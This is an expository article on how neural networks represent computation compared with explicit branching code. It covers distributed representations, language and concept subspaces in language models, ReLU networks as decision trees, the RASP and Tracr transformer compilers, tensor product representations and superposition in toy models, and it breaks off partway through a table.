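# Neural networks and explicit programs: shared graded representations compared with branching code

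## How a program branches and how a network computes

A computer program is a list of instructions that people write. An artificial neural network is a large collection of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Both can do the same job. A program that must treat two cases differently often contains separate code for each and a test that picks between them. A trained network usually has no such test. Every input passes through the same numbers, but how strongly each learned pattern contributes to the result varies from case to case. This difference affects whether a network has parts that one can remove or repair, how far it reuses in one case what it learned from another, and how anyone could find out what it has learned.

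### The vocabulary of code

A variable is a named place in memory that holds a value. For example, the variable `language` might hold "French". A branch is a point where a condition determines which piece of code runs. Most programming languages mark it with `if` and `else`. A function is a named piece of code that other code can run, or call, by giving its name and the values it needs (its parameters).

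A module is a part of a system that performs one function and that a programmer can change without disturbing the rest. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed three benefits programmers hoped to gain from modules. Separate groups could write them with little communication, one could be changed drastically without changing the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. His example was a small indexing program that stores lines of text, produces every rotation of each line's words, and prints the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas divided it into modules in two ways. The first division followed the steps of the processing. Most of its modules worked on the same tables in memory, and a decision to stop packing four characters into each memory word would have meant changing every module. In the second division, each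 module hid a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how the lines were stored in memory. The other modules called its functions, and the interfaces between modules shrank to little more than function names and parameters.

Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could be identical once assembled into the form that the machine runs. That form is used only to run the program, and people use other forms to change and understand it. A trained network exists only in the form that runs, since nobody wrote source text for it.

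### The vocabulary of networks

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The numbers the neurons produce for a given input are called activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) calls this the representation space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a subspace is a set of such directions.

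A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. The property is present to the degree that the activations point that way. Olah admits in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note, that the term is hard to define more tightly. Requiring that a person be able to put a feature into words excludes features that people do not understand. But if any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is as much a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, and grants that this is fuzzy.

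Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep a separate list of activations for each word or word fragment in a text. In every layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (ordinary layers of neurons) transforms the activations at each position.

The oldest idea in this vocabulary is the distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with the simplest design, a local representation, in which one neuron stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons stands for each thing, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many things. To store a new pattern, training changes many weights very slightly. No one can then point to the place where the network stores a particular item, because an inactive pattern exists only as the weights' tendency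 to recreate it.

Hinton and colleagues saw generalization as the main benefit of shared representations. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The weight changes alter the effects of the chimpanzee pattern and every similar pattern, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises without any further step. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections gradually confine the fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes. A network with one neuron per animal needs an extra process to extend the fact from one animal to another.

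They also wrote that a distributed network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. But they expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Their 1986 theory therefore already allowed for both sharing and separation in the same system.

In the study of trained networks, a circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. Ablation means switching off a part to see what stops working. For instance, *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* replaces the output of one attention head at a time with its average to see how this affects the model's prediction of antonyms.

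### The opposite of a word in two languages

Take the task of returning the opposite of a word, in English or in French. A programmer in a hurry might write a branch for each language:

```
def opposite(word, language):
    if language == "English":
        if word == "small": return "large"
        if word == "hot":   return "cold"
    else:
        if word == "petit": return "grand"
        if word == "chaud": return "froid"
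```

The two halves have nothing in common. Deleting the French half leaves English intact, and adding "tall" to the English half does nothing for French. A more careful programmer would keep the languages in dictionaries and write the opposites once:

```
def opposite(word, language):
    concept = look_up(word, language)
    result  = antonym(concept)
    return express(result, language)
```

Both languages now call the one function `antonym`, and a new pair of opposites serves both as soon as the dictionaries contain the words.

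A network can do the task without a branch or a call. A toy version needs three activations. One stands for size (−1 for small, +1 for large), another for temperature (−1 for cold, +1 for hot) and the third for language (−1 for English, +1 for French). The concept SMALL is then the vector (−1, 0, 0), French is (0, 0, 1), and the word "petit" is their sum, (−1, 0, 1). One set of weights reverses the signs of size and temperature and leaves language unchanged, which turns "petit" into (1, 0, 1). To choose a word, the network multiplies this result by the vector of each word in its vocabulary, number by number, and adds up the products. "Grand" scores 2, "chaud" and "froid" score 1, "large" and "petit" score 0, and the other English words score less. Given "small", the same weights produce "large".

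The toy network also behaves in ways the code cannot. If the language activation is 0.2 instead of 1, "grand" scores 1.2 and "large" scores 0.8, and at zero they tie. If the weight that reverses size is ablated, the network can no longer produce the opposite of "small" in either language, while "hot" and "chaud" still work.

Something close to this sum appears in real language models. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write it as

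z = z_C + z_ℓ

where z_C carries the concept and z_ℓ the language, each in its own subspace at right angles to the other, so that either can change alone. A transformer is well suited to sums of this kind, since each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, with a method called activation patching: run the model on two prompts, copy activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and see what comes out. One prompt asked for BOOK to go from German into Italian, the other for LEMON to go from French into Chinese. When they copied activations from the BOOK run into the LEMON run at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered with the Chinese for lemon. At layers 12 to about 16 it answered with the Italian for lemon, and at later layers with the Italian for book. In the middle range, then, the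 language had changed and the concept had not.

That pattern would also fit a model that has a separate, entangled version of each concept for every language. To distinguish these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over several languages and inserted the average. If the versions were entangled, the average should have been useless, but the model's translations improved. They found the same in several other models. This is good evidence that concept and language vary independently, though it does not test whether the two subspaces lie at right angles.

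In a study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced the features behind each answer. The researchers found features for the operation (antonym), the operand ("small") and the language, and they could exchange each set separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, the model gave opposites of "hot" in all three languages. Exchanging the language features changed the language of the answer and left the rest of the computation unchanged.

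The real model is less tidy than the toy example. The researchers had to raise the synonym features to about four times their natural activation before the answer flipped, and they used six times. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in the simplified circuits for all three. The features for "large" had stronger direct links to the English word than to the words in the other languages, which makes English something like the default. One important step, from "antonym" to "large", works partly by changing the attention pattern, which the tracing method could not capture.

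Researchers can compute and adjust the language part of the sum. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) obtains a language vector by averaging a model's activations over many texts in one language and subtracting the average over all languages, on the assumption that content common to translations cancels out. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) multiplies a similar vector by an adjustable number α and adds it to the activations. Some feature directions do seem to be specific to one language. When Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ablated a language's directions in *LangFIR*, the model's prediction error rose only for that language. So a model can share its treatment of concepts across languages and still keep separate directions that mark which language is in use.

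### Selection by degrees

A short formula connects the branch to the dial. Let A and B be two computations on an input x, let s be a number that measures how far the input favours A, and let k set the steepness of the choice. A soft gate mixes the two:

y = g·A(x) + (1 − g)·B(x), with g = sigmoid(k·s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·s))

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At s = 1 and k = 1, g is 0.73, so both sides contribute. If A gives 10 and B gives 20, the output is about 12.7. At k = 10, g is 0.99995 and the output is 10.0005, which is practically the same as taking branch A. But even a steep gate mixes both sides when s is close to 0. With k = 10 and s = 0.1, g is again 0.73, and at s = 0 it is 0.5 for any k.

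Even a steep gate differs from a true branch in two ways. First, a program that takes side A never runs B, whereas the formula computes both and multiplies one by nearly zero. Second, the gate has a slope everywhere, and training usually works by following slopes, that is, by measuring how the output changes when a number changes a little. The gate's slope with respect to s is k·g·(1 − g), which at s = 1 is about 0.20 for k = 1 and about 0.0005 for k = 10. A hard branch is flat except where it jumps, which is one reason networks trained this way start out with graded selection.

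The formula does not specify what A and B are. They might share no weights or most of them. Whether the selection between them is all-or-nothing or graded is therefore a different question from whether they share weights. The antonym task has an example of each combination.

| | Separate machinery | Shared machinery |
|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing selection** | An `if` with its own list of opposites for each language | Both languages call the one function `antonym` |
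| **Graded selection** | A soft gate that mixes the outputs of an English network and a French network | One set of weights acts on a concept vector plus a language vector |

People who contrast programs with networks tend to compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changes two things at once. Programs also share parts. In Parnas's better design, almost every action of the system used the line-storage module. But programmers share code by name, so they can search for every place that calls `antonym`, and a call either runs the function as written or does not run it. A network's weights have no such names to search for, and two tasks can share some features but not others, as the English, French and Chinese prompts did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single model can also fit more than one cell, with shared machinery for concepts and separate directions for languages.

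### Matching the terms

Olah's 2022 note on mechanistic interpretability proposes a systematic comparison of programs and networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it produces its outputs. The note matches the terms as follows.

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
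| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The parameters of a network are chiefly its weights, which Olah compares to a program's binary, the compiled form that a machine runs, rather than to its readable source code. The binary is the right comparison because, as Parnas remarked, the boundaries between modules may not be visible in the final code. Someone reverse engineering a binary has no variable names and must work out which stretches of memory belong together and what each one represents. Someone studying a network has to divide its activations into features in much the same way. A weight means little without knowing what the two neurons it connects respond to, just as `y = x + 5` means little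 without knowing what x and y are.

The comparison also explains why understanding a network might be feasible. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large program by listing what it does to each input. Programmers can understand it through its code, which is a finite description of its behaviour. A network's weights are also finite, though very numerous. Olah adds that programs tend to have convenient memory layouts, partly because processors work on whole bytes, and that the fixed function inside each neuron similarly encourages features to line up with single neurons. Many neurons nevertheless respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret.

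The table has no row for the branch, the function call or the module, because Olah puts variables first. It therefore does not settle which cell of the two-by-two table a network occupies. *Understanding LLMs*, an introduction to the field, calls "it's like a computer program" an inadequate explanation of language models and instead describes circuits that form during training. Olah's claim could still hold for a network that contains no branches, because it is about how to investigate a network.

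### Composition and superposition

So far, "shared" has meant two different things, and a classic example from neuroscience separates them. Simon Thorpe described four ways that on-or-off neurons might represent coloured shapes. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses his examples to argue that the term "distributed" mixes two ideas. Composition represents an object by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. The codes compare as follows for sixteen objects, made from four colours and four shapes.

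| Thorpe's name | What a neuron stands for | Neurons | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One coloured shape, such as "green square" | 16 | No | No |
| Semi-local | One colour or one shape | 8 | Yes | No |
| Semi-distributed | Part of several colours, or part of several shapes | Fewer than 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Highly distributed | Nothing on its own; only the whole pattern has a meaning | 4 | No | Yes |

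In the semi-distributed code, neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square. Thorpe's names for the codes suggest a single scale from local to distributed, but Olah interprets the semi-local and highly distributed codes as saving neurons by opposite methods. *Local versus distributed* (2005) had already called the terms local and distributed a poor description of neural coding strategies.

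The local code, though it seems wasteful, lets a single neuron make distinctions that it could not make from a compositional code. Suppose a neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. This is easy if its inputs are one neuron per coloured shape. It is impossible if its inputs are separate neurons for colours and shapes and it simply adds up their weighted signals. If the weights for black, white, circle and triangle are b, w, c and t, and the firing threshold is T, then firing for black circles and white triangles requires b + c > T and w + t > T, so the four weights must add up to more than 2T. Not firing for black triangles or white circles requires b + t ≤ T and w + c ≤ T, so the same weights must add up to at most 2T, which is a contradiction.

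Hinton and colleagues treated this as one side of the binding problem. The other side appears when two objects are present at once. The neurons for red, blue, circle and square are all on, and the activations don't show whether the circle is red or blue. A conventional program avoids this difficulty by keeping a separate record of each object's colour and shape.

Experimenters can also misread the local code. A common test for a feature is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some property. A probe for "red" will succeed on the local code because it can add up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on, even though the code has no feature for red that anything else relies on. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is in a format that later stages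 could use, and whether later stages actually use it. A successful probe shows at most that the information is there and easy to read. To find out whether the network uses it, experimenters have to intervene, as they did in the patching and swapping experiments on the antonym and translation tasks.

A network has a limited number of activation patterns, so using more of them for composition leaves fewer for superposition. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, which can represent either four yes-or-no features that combine freely or sixteen items that never occur together. In general, m neurons can represent either about m freely combining features or a number of separate items that grows exponentially with m, though a later layer needs a non-linear step to read out those items. A network can mix the two when features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. Most combinations of features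 then hardly ever occur, so the network can use their patterns for other features, with some interference.

The kind of sharing relevant to the antonym task is composition. French and English can use the same weights because opposites work the same way in both languages, and a fact learned in one can carry over to the other. Features in superposition share neurons because there are more features than neurons and the features rarely occur together. These features may be unrelated, and learning about one doesn't help with the other. Finding the same neuron active in two tasks is therefore not enough to establish which kind of sharing is present.

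## Networks constructed to run programs and hold symbols

A neural network's arithmetic can implement conditions, variables and ordered strings of symbols. Researchers have worked out weights that make a network reproduce a decision tree, run a short program, or store words together with their order. These constructions show what a network can do in principle, but not whether training produces anything similar. Researchers have checked this for some of the constructions.

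### Neurons as conditions

The function that replaces negative sums with zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its formula is max(0, x), and in code it is a branch:

```
def relu(x):
    if x > 0: return x
    else:     return 0
```

Two rectified linear units can compute the absolute value of a number, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If x is 3, the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

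Each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Within one pattern, the units that are off contribute nothing and the others pass on their sums unchanged, so the network computes a linear function: it multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds. A different pattern gives a different linear function. Many networks cannot produce all 2ⁿ patterns. The two units for |x| can never both be on, and n units that read one input number switch at no more than n points, which divide the line into at most n + 1 stretches. With n separate inputs and one unit reading each, all 2ⁿ patterns occur.

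A ReLU that is off contributes exactly zero, whereas a sigmoid gate always lets a little through. But unlike an ordinary branch, a ReLU does not make the output jump when it switches, because a sum just above zero produces an output just above zero. Different on/off patterns also share units. If all 2ⁿ patterns of n ReLUs occur, each unit is on in half of them and uses the same outgoing weights each time.

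### Every ReLU network is also a decision tree

A decision tree is a program made entirely of nested `if` statements. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, proved that a ReLU network computes exactly the same function as such a tree. For two layers with weights W₀ and W₁, the reason fits on one line:

W₁ᵀ · ReLU(W₀ᵀx) = W₁ᵀ D W₀ᵀx

Here D is a matrix of zeros with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on. The root of the tree tests whether the first unit is on, the next level tests the second unit, and so on through the layer. The results determine D, and therefore the single matrix that maps the input to the next layer, whose units are tested next. Each path ends at a leaf, which contains a single linear function of the input.

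Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The equivalent decision tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but no input can reach most of them. For example, if x is below −1.16, it is also below 0.32, so the second test is unnecessary. Pruning left five leaves, each a straight line, which meet at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. These lines show that the network did not learn the symmetry of x², since the boundaries are not mirror images of each other, and that the outermost lines continue straight where x² curves away.

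The explanation works because there are only five lines. A first layer of 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ leaves, about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin calls intractable. Pruning every leaf that contains no training data would help, but it could still leave a list of cases, with one rule for each training example. The tree also hides what the leaves have in common. Changing one weight in the network alters the functions at a large share of the leaves, yet they appear in the tree as unrelated rules. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, count this sharing among the advantages of the network form, since M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The equivalence holds for any ReLU network, even one with random weights, so it cannot show whether a particular network has learned rules. For smooth activation functions the tree becomes infinitely wide, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful.

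*Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes how to convert any decision tree of height h into a three-layer network, with one first-layer neuron for each of the tree's 2^h − 1 tests. For a tree of height 10, the network computes all 1,023 tests on every input, while a program that runs the tree performs only ten.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

A decision tree doesn't resemble the way a transformer works, with attention heads that move information between positions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language called RASP whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. Two sequences come built in: `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on). Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. The operation `select` compares all pairs of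 positions and marks those that meet a condition, which corresponds to an attention pattern. The operation `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `indices` is 0, 1, 2 and `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, so the first position selects the last, the middle selects itself, and the last selects the first. Each position selects only one letter, so `aggregate` copies that letter, and the result is "yeh". Computing `length` also requires an attention step, in which every position averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. For a string of three letters, the average is 1/3, which an MLP inverts to get 3.

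RASP's `if` selects a value at each position. For example, `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o" by choosing between a letter and a dash. The condition doesn't affect which layers run, because every input passes through all of them. RASP also lacks loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer cannot repeat its layers as needed. A programmer can define one selector and use it in several places, but the compiled network may need a separate attention head for each use.

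*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes short RASP programs as functions that are easy for a transformer to represent. Weiss and colleagues tested whether training produces them. For each of eight tasks, they trained transformers of the size RASP predicted, and on seven tasks the best network scored above 99.5%. But the attention patterns fully matched the program only on the task of counting how often each token occurs. In the network that reversed strings, the second-layer head did exactly what `flip` does in the program, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of averaging evenly. The sorting program needs two layers, yet networks with one layer averaged 99.0%. They seem to have relied on the small alphabet, counting each letter and writing the letters out in order. When the researchers also trained the attention patterns to match the programs, networks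 learned the written solutions to three of the harder tasks with over 99% accuracy. So the networks could learn programmed solutions, but training on the task alone often produced different ones.

Correct outputs are therefore weak evidence of which program a network runs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used RASP to build transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks by how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. This comparison distinguished the sorting programs from the counting programs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the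 counting programs.

### Tracr, from program to weights

The RASP compiler of Weiss and colleagues produces a plan of heads and layers without any weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that fills in the weights. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
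frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For "xacx", the program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values that each variable can take. It translates each operation separately, so `is_x` becomes a small MLP and the averaging step becomes an attention head. An MLP that maps one set of categories to another works as a lookup table. Tracr then assigns the pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and assembles the weight matrices. The residual stream for this program has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. Two of the network's four layers do nothing, because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers whether or not the program needs them.

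Compiled weights are much easier to read than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace throughout the network, at right angles to all the others, so variables never interfere and setting a variable's dimensions to zero would erase it. Most possible connections are absent, and Tracr omits layer normalization, a step in standard transformers that rescales the activations. Lindner and colleagues describe the compiled models as sparse, inefficient and not necessarily realistic, although training could in principle reach such weights.

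To make the compiled networks more realistic, the researchers froze their weights and used gradient descent to train a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features that the task did not need and kept less important ones in superposition. Reducing the number of dimensions was enough to make the representations of different variables overlap, even though the program stayed the same.

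Lindner and colleagues intended Tracr mainly as a source of networks with known mechanisms, for testing interpretability tools. A tool that fails on these neatly organized networks will probably fail on trained ones too. Success is weaker evidence that a tool will work on trained networks, because a trained network seldom represents each variable in its own subspace.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

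Other researchers have also compiled symbolic rules into networks. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents a language for transformers that is modelled on production systems, the collections of if-then rules used in cognitive science. This work is part of an older dispute about whether networks can account for structured thought.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time were not viable models of the mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property, called systematicity, by construction, because it produces both sentences from the same words and the same rule of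 combination. The networks of the time did not have it by construction. Some critics replied that specialized networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued, and others that people are less systematic.

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them, but if a network represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same representation. This is the binding problem again, with subject and object in place of colour and shape.

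### Tensor products

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, define it in terms of fillers and roles. A filler is an element, such as "cats", and a role is its position, such as subject. Each has its own vector, and the representation of the whole structure is

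T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Take the fillers A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), and the roles first = (0.6, 0.8) and second = (0.8, −0.6). The two roles are at right angles and each has length 1. The string "AB" is then

```
A ⊗ first        B ⊗ second         "AB"
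[0.6  0.8]   +   [2.4  -1.8]   =   [3.0  -1.0]
[1.2  1.6]       [0.8  -0.6]       [2.0   1.0]
```

The string "BA" is B ⊗ first + A ⊗ second, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). The order of the letters now matters, whereas A + B and B + A are both (4, 3).

The first letter can be found by unbinding, which multiplies each row of the grid by the role "first", number by number, and adds the products. For "AB", the top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, which together are exactly A. The first letter is fully recoverable even though every number in the grid depends on both letters and no single neuron holds the first one.

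Recovery is less exact when the roles are not at right angles. Suppose "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0.6, 0.8). "AB" then has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and unbinding with "first" gives (2.8, 2.6). That is A plus 0.6 times B, because the two roles overlap by 0.6. This leakage is called crosstalk, and here it puts the result closer to B than to A. Unbinding with (1, −0.75) instead removes the crosstalk and returns A, which is (1, 2), because that vector gives 1 when multiplied with "first" and 0 with "second". Such a vector exists whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Roles cannot be linearly independent when there are more of them than dimensions, so some crosstalk may remain.

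In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) built a version of the programming language Lisp, including its conditionals, from vector operations. Their design allows crosstalk and corrects it afterward. It stores a pair as the sum of two bindings, one for the left role and one for the right. Binding compresses each product to the length of the original vectors, so the vectors don't grow as lists are nested, but unbinding yields only an approximation. A cleanup memory then replaces the noisy result with the most similar known symbol. This shows that vectors can support general computation. But the system relies on an interpreter and a lookup table written in ordinary code, so it isn't evidence that a network would organize itself this way.

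Tensor products counter the claim that networks cannot be systematic. A network that stores "AB" as a sum of bindings can also store "BA" using the same vectors. It needs only 1,010 vectors for 1,000 words and 10 positions, compared with 10,000 if every word had a separate vector for every position. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that such a network merely implements a symbol system. Smolensky had also designed the representation by hand. He wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak to produce it, though he expected that networks able to learn language would one day need this kind of explanation.

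### Tensor products in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces tensor products. They fitted the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to the vectors a trained network uses to encode its inputs, adjusting the filler vectors fᵢ, the role vectors rᵢ, W and b. They then replaced the network's encoding with the formula's output and counted how often the rest of the network still produced the right answer.

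The first experiments used four kinds of small network (MLPs, recurrent networks and two types of transformer) trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other. A formula with the same role for every letter failed on all three tasks. It worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the input order is irrelevant, which is a good sign that the method responds to what a network stores. The number of adjustable parameters does not explain the fit, because roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse even though there were 729 of them, compared with 21 for position.

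They also fitted the formula to seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-2-XL, using each model's vector for the full stop after a list or sentence. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector, could generally do so from the formula's output too. This test shows how the models store the information but doesn't show whether they use it. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers replaced the encodings of the input at every layer with the formula's output while the model did arithmetic, syllogisms, code execution and three kinds of sentence transformation. With roles tailored to each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

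To test whether the bindings affect the model's output, McCoy and colleagues edited them one at a time. They subtracted the formula's vector for one filler in its role and added the vector for another. For instance, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject succeeded 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Replacing a word usually worked even when they edited only that word's position in the text. Moving a word usually required edits at other positions too, so the model seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about words.

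These results would also be possible if the networks stored "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as unrelated items. The researchers therefore left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. For nearly all the networks, the formula scored clearly higher than is possible without a systematic link between fillers and roles. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the standard transformer trained to interleave letters. This test provides the study's strongest evidence for composition, because the formula could predict the missing combinations only if the networks built them from reusable parts.

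In this method, the experimenters propose the roles, and a good fit does not prove that the network uses every distinction those roles make. Several related binding schemes, including the one in the vector-based Lisp, are special cases of the formula, so a good fit does not show which one the network uses. The method also describes the encodings without explaining how the network computes them. The most important limit is that all the tasks are fully systematic, meaning that a short symbolic program could do each one perfectly. Most work with natural language is not fully systematic, and networks outperform every known symbolic program at it.

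The match was imperfect even on systematic material. When the separate network reconstructed complex sentences from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's cleaner versions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure. They favour Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. But some of what the formula removed may be information that the model needs for other purposes, even though it hindered the reconstruction.

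A year earlier, Griffiths, McCoy and colleagues had argued that modern networks combine familiar elements and produce new sentences well enough, by the standards applied to people, to undermine the case that human thought must be symbolic. In their account, symbols describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, and the network's processes approximate the solution. They noted that networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated. They left open how symbolic the internal processes are and called for studies of the mechanisms. In the 2026 results, the internal processing also involves symbols, at least approximate ones.

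Neither account implies that trained networks are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. In their own test, they withheld some combinations from the formula but not from the networks' training. They suggest that a network may develop compositional encodings only for the combinations it has encountered.

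## Many features in few neurons: what shared space gains and costs

A programmer can declare another variable when one is needed, but a network's width is fixed before training, so it may have to store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Whether it is worth the interference depends mainly on how often the features occur together.

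### A network that has to compress its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial data. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

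h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and the bias b shifts each reading up or down. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

One of these networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer at right angles. The less important features shared dimensions first, and eventually the most important ones did too. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were,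 because in a linear network the interference always cancels the gain.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how rare they are, as the smallest case shows. Suppose two equally important features have one dimension between them, and each is present with probability p. The network can dedicate the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can point the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the other's negative reading and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are present, they partly cancel, and the error for each equals the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is then p²/3, which is lower whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with a dedicated dimension; at p = 1, the losses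 are 0.33 and 0.08. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly from one arrangement to the other as sparsity and importance change.

### Five features in two dimensions

When a network represents five equally important and sufficiently rare features in two dimensions, their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the reading for each of its neighbours is 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU removes this interference and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. The table shows what happens when two features are active.

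| Active | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
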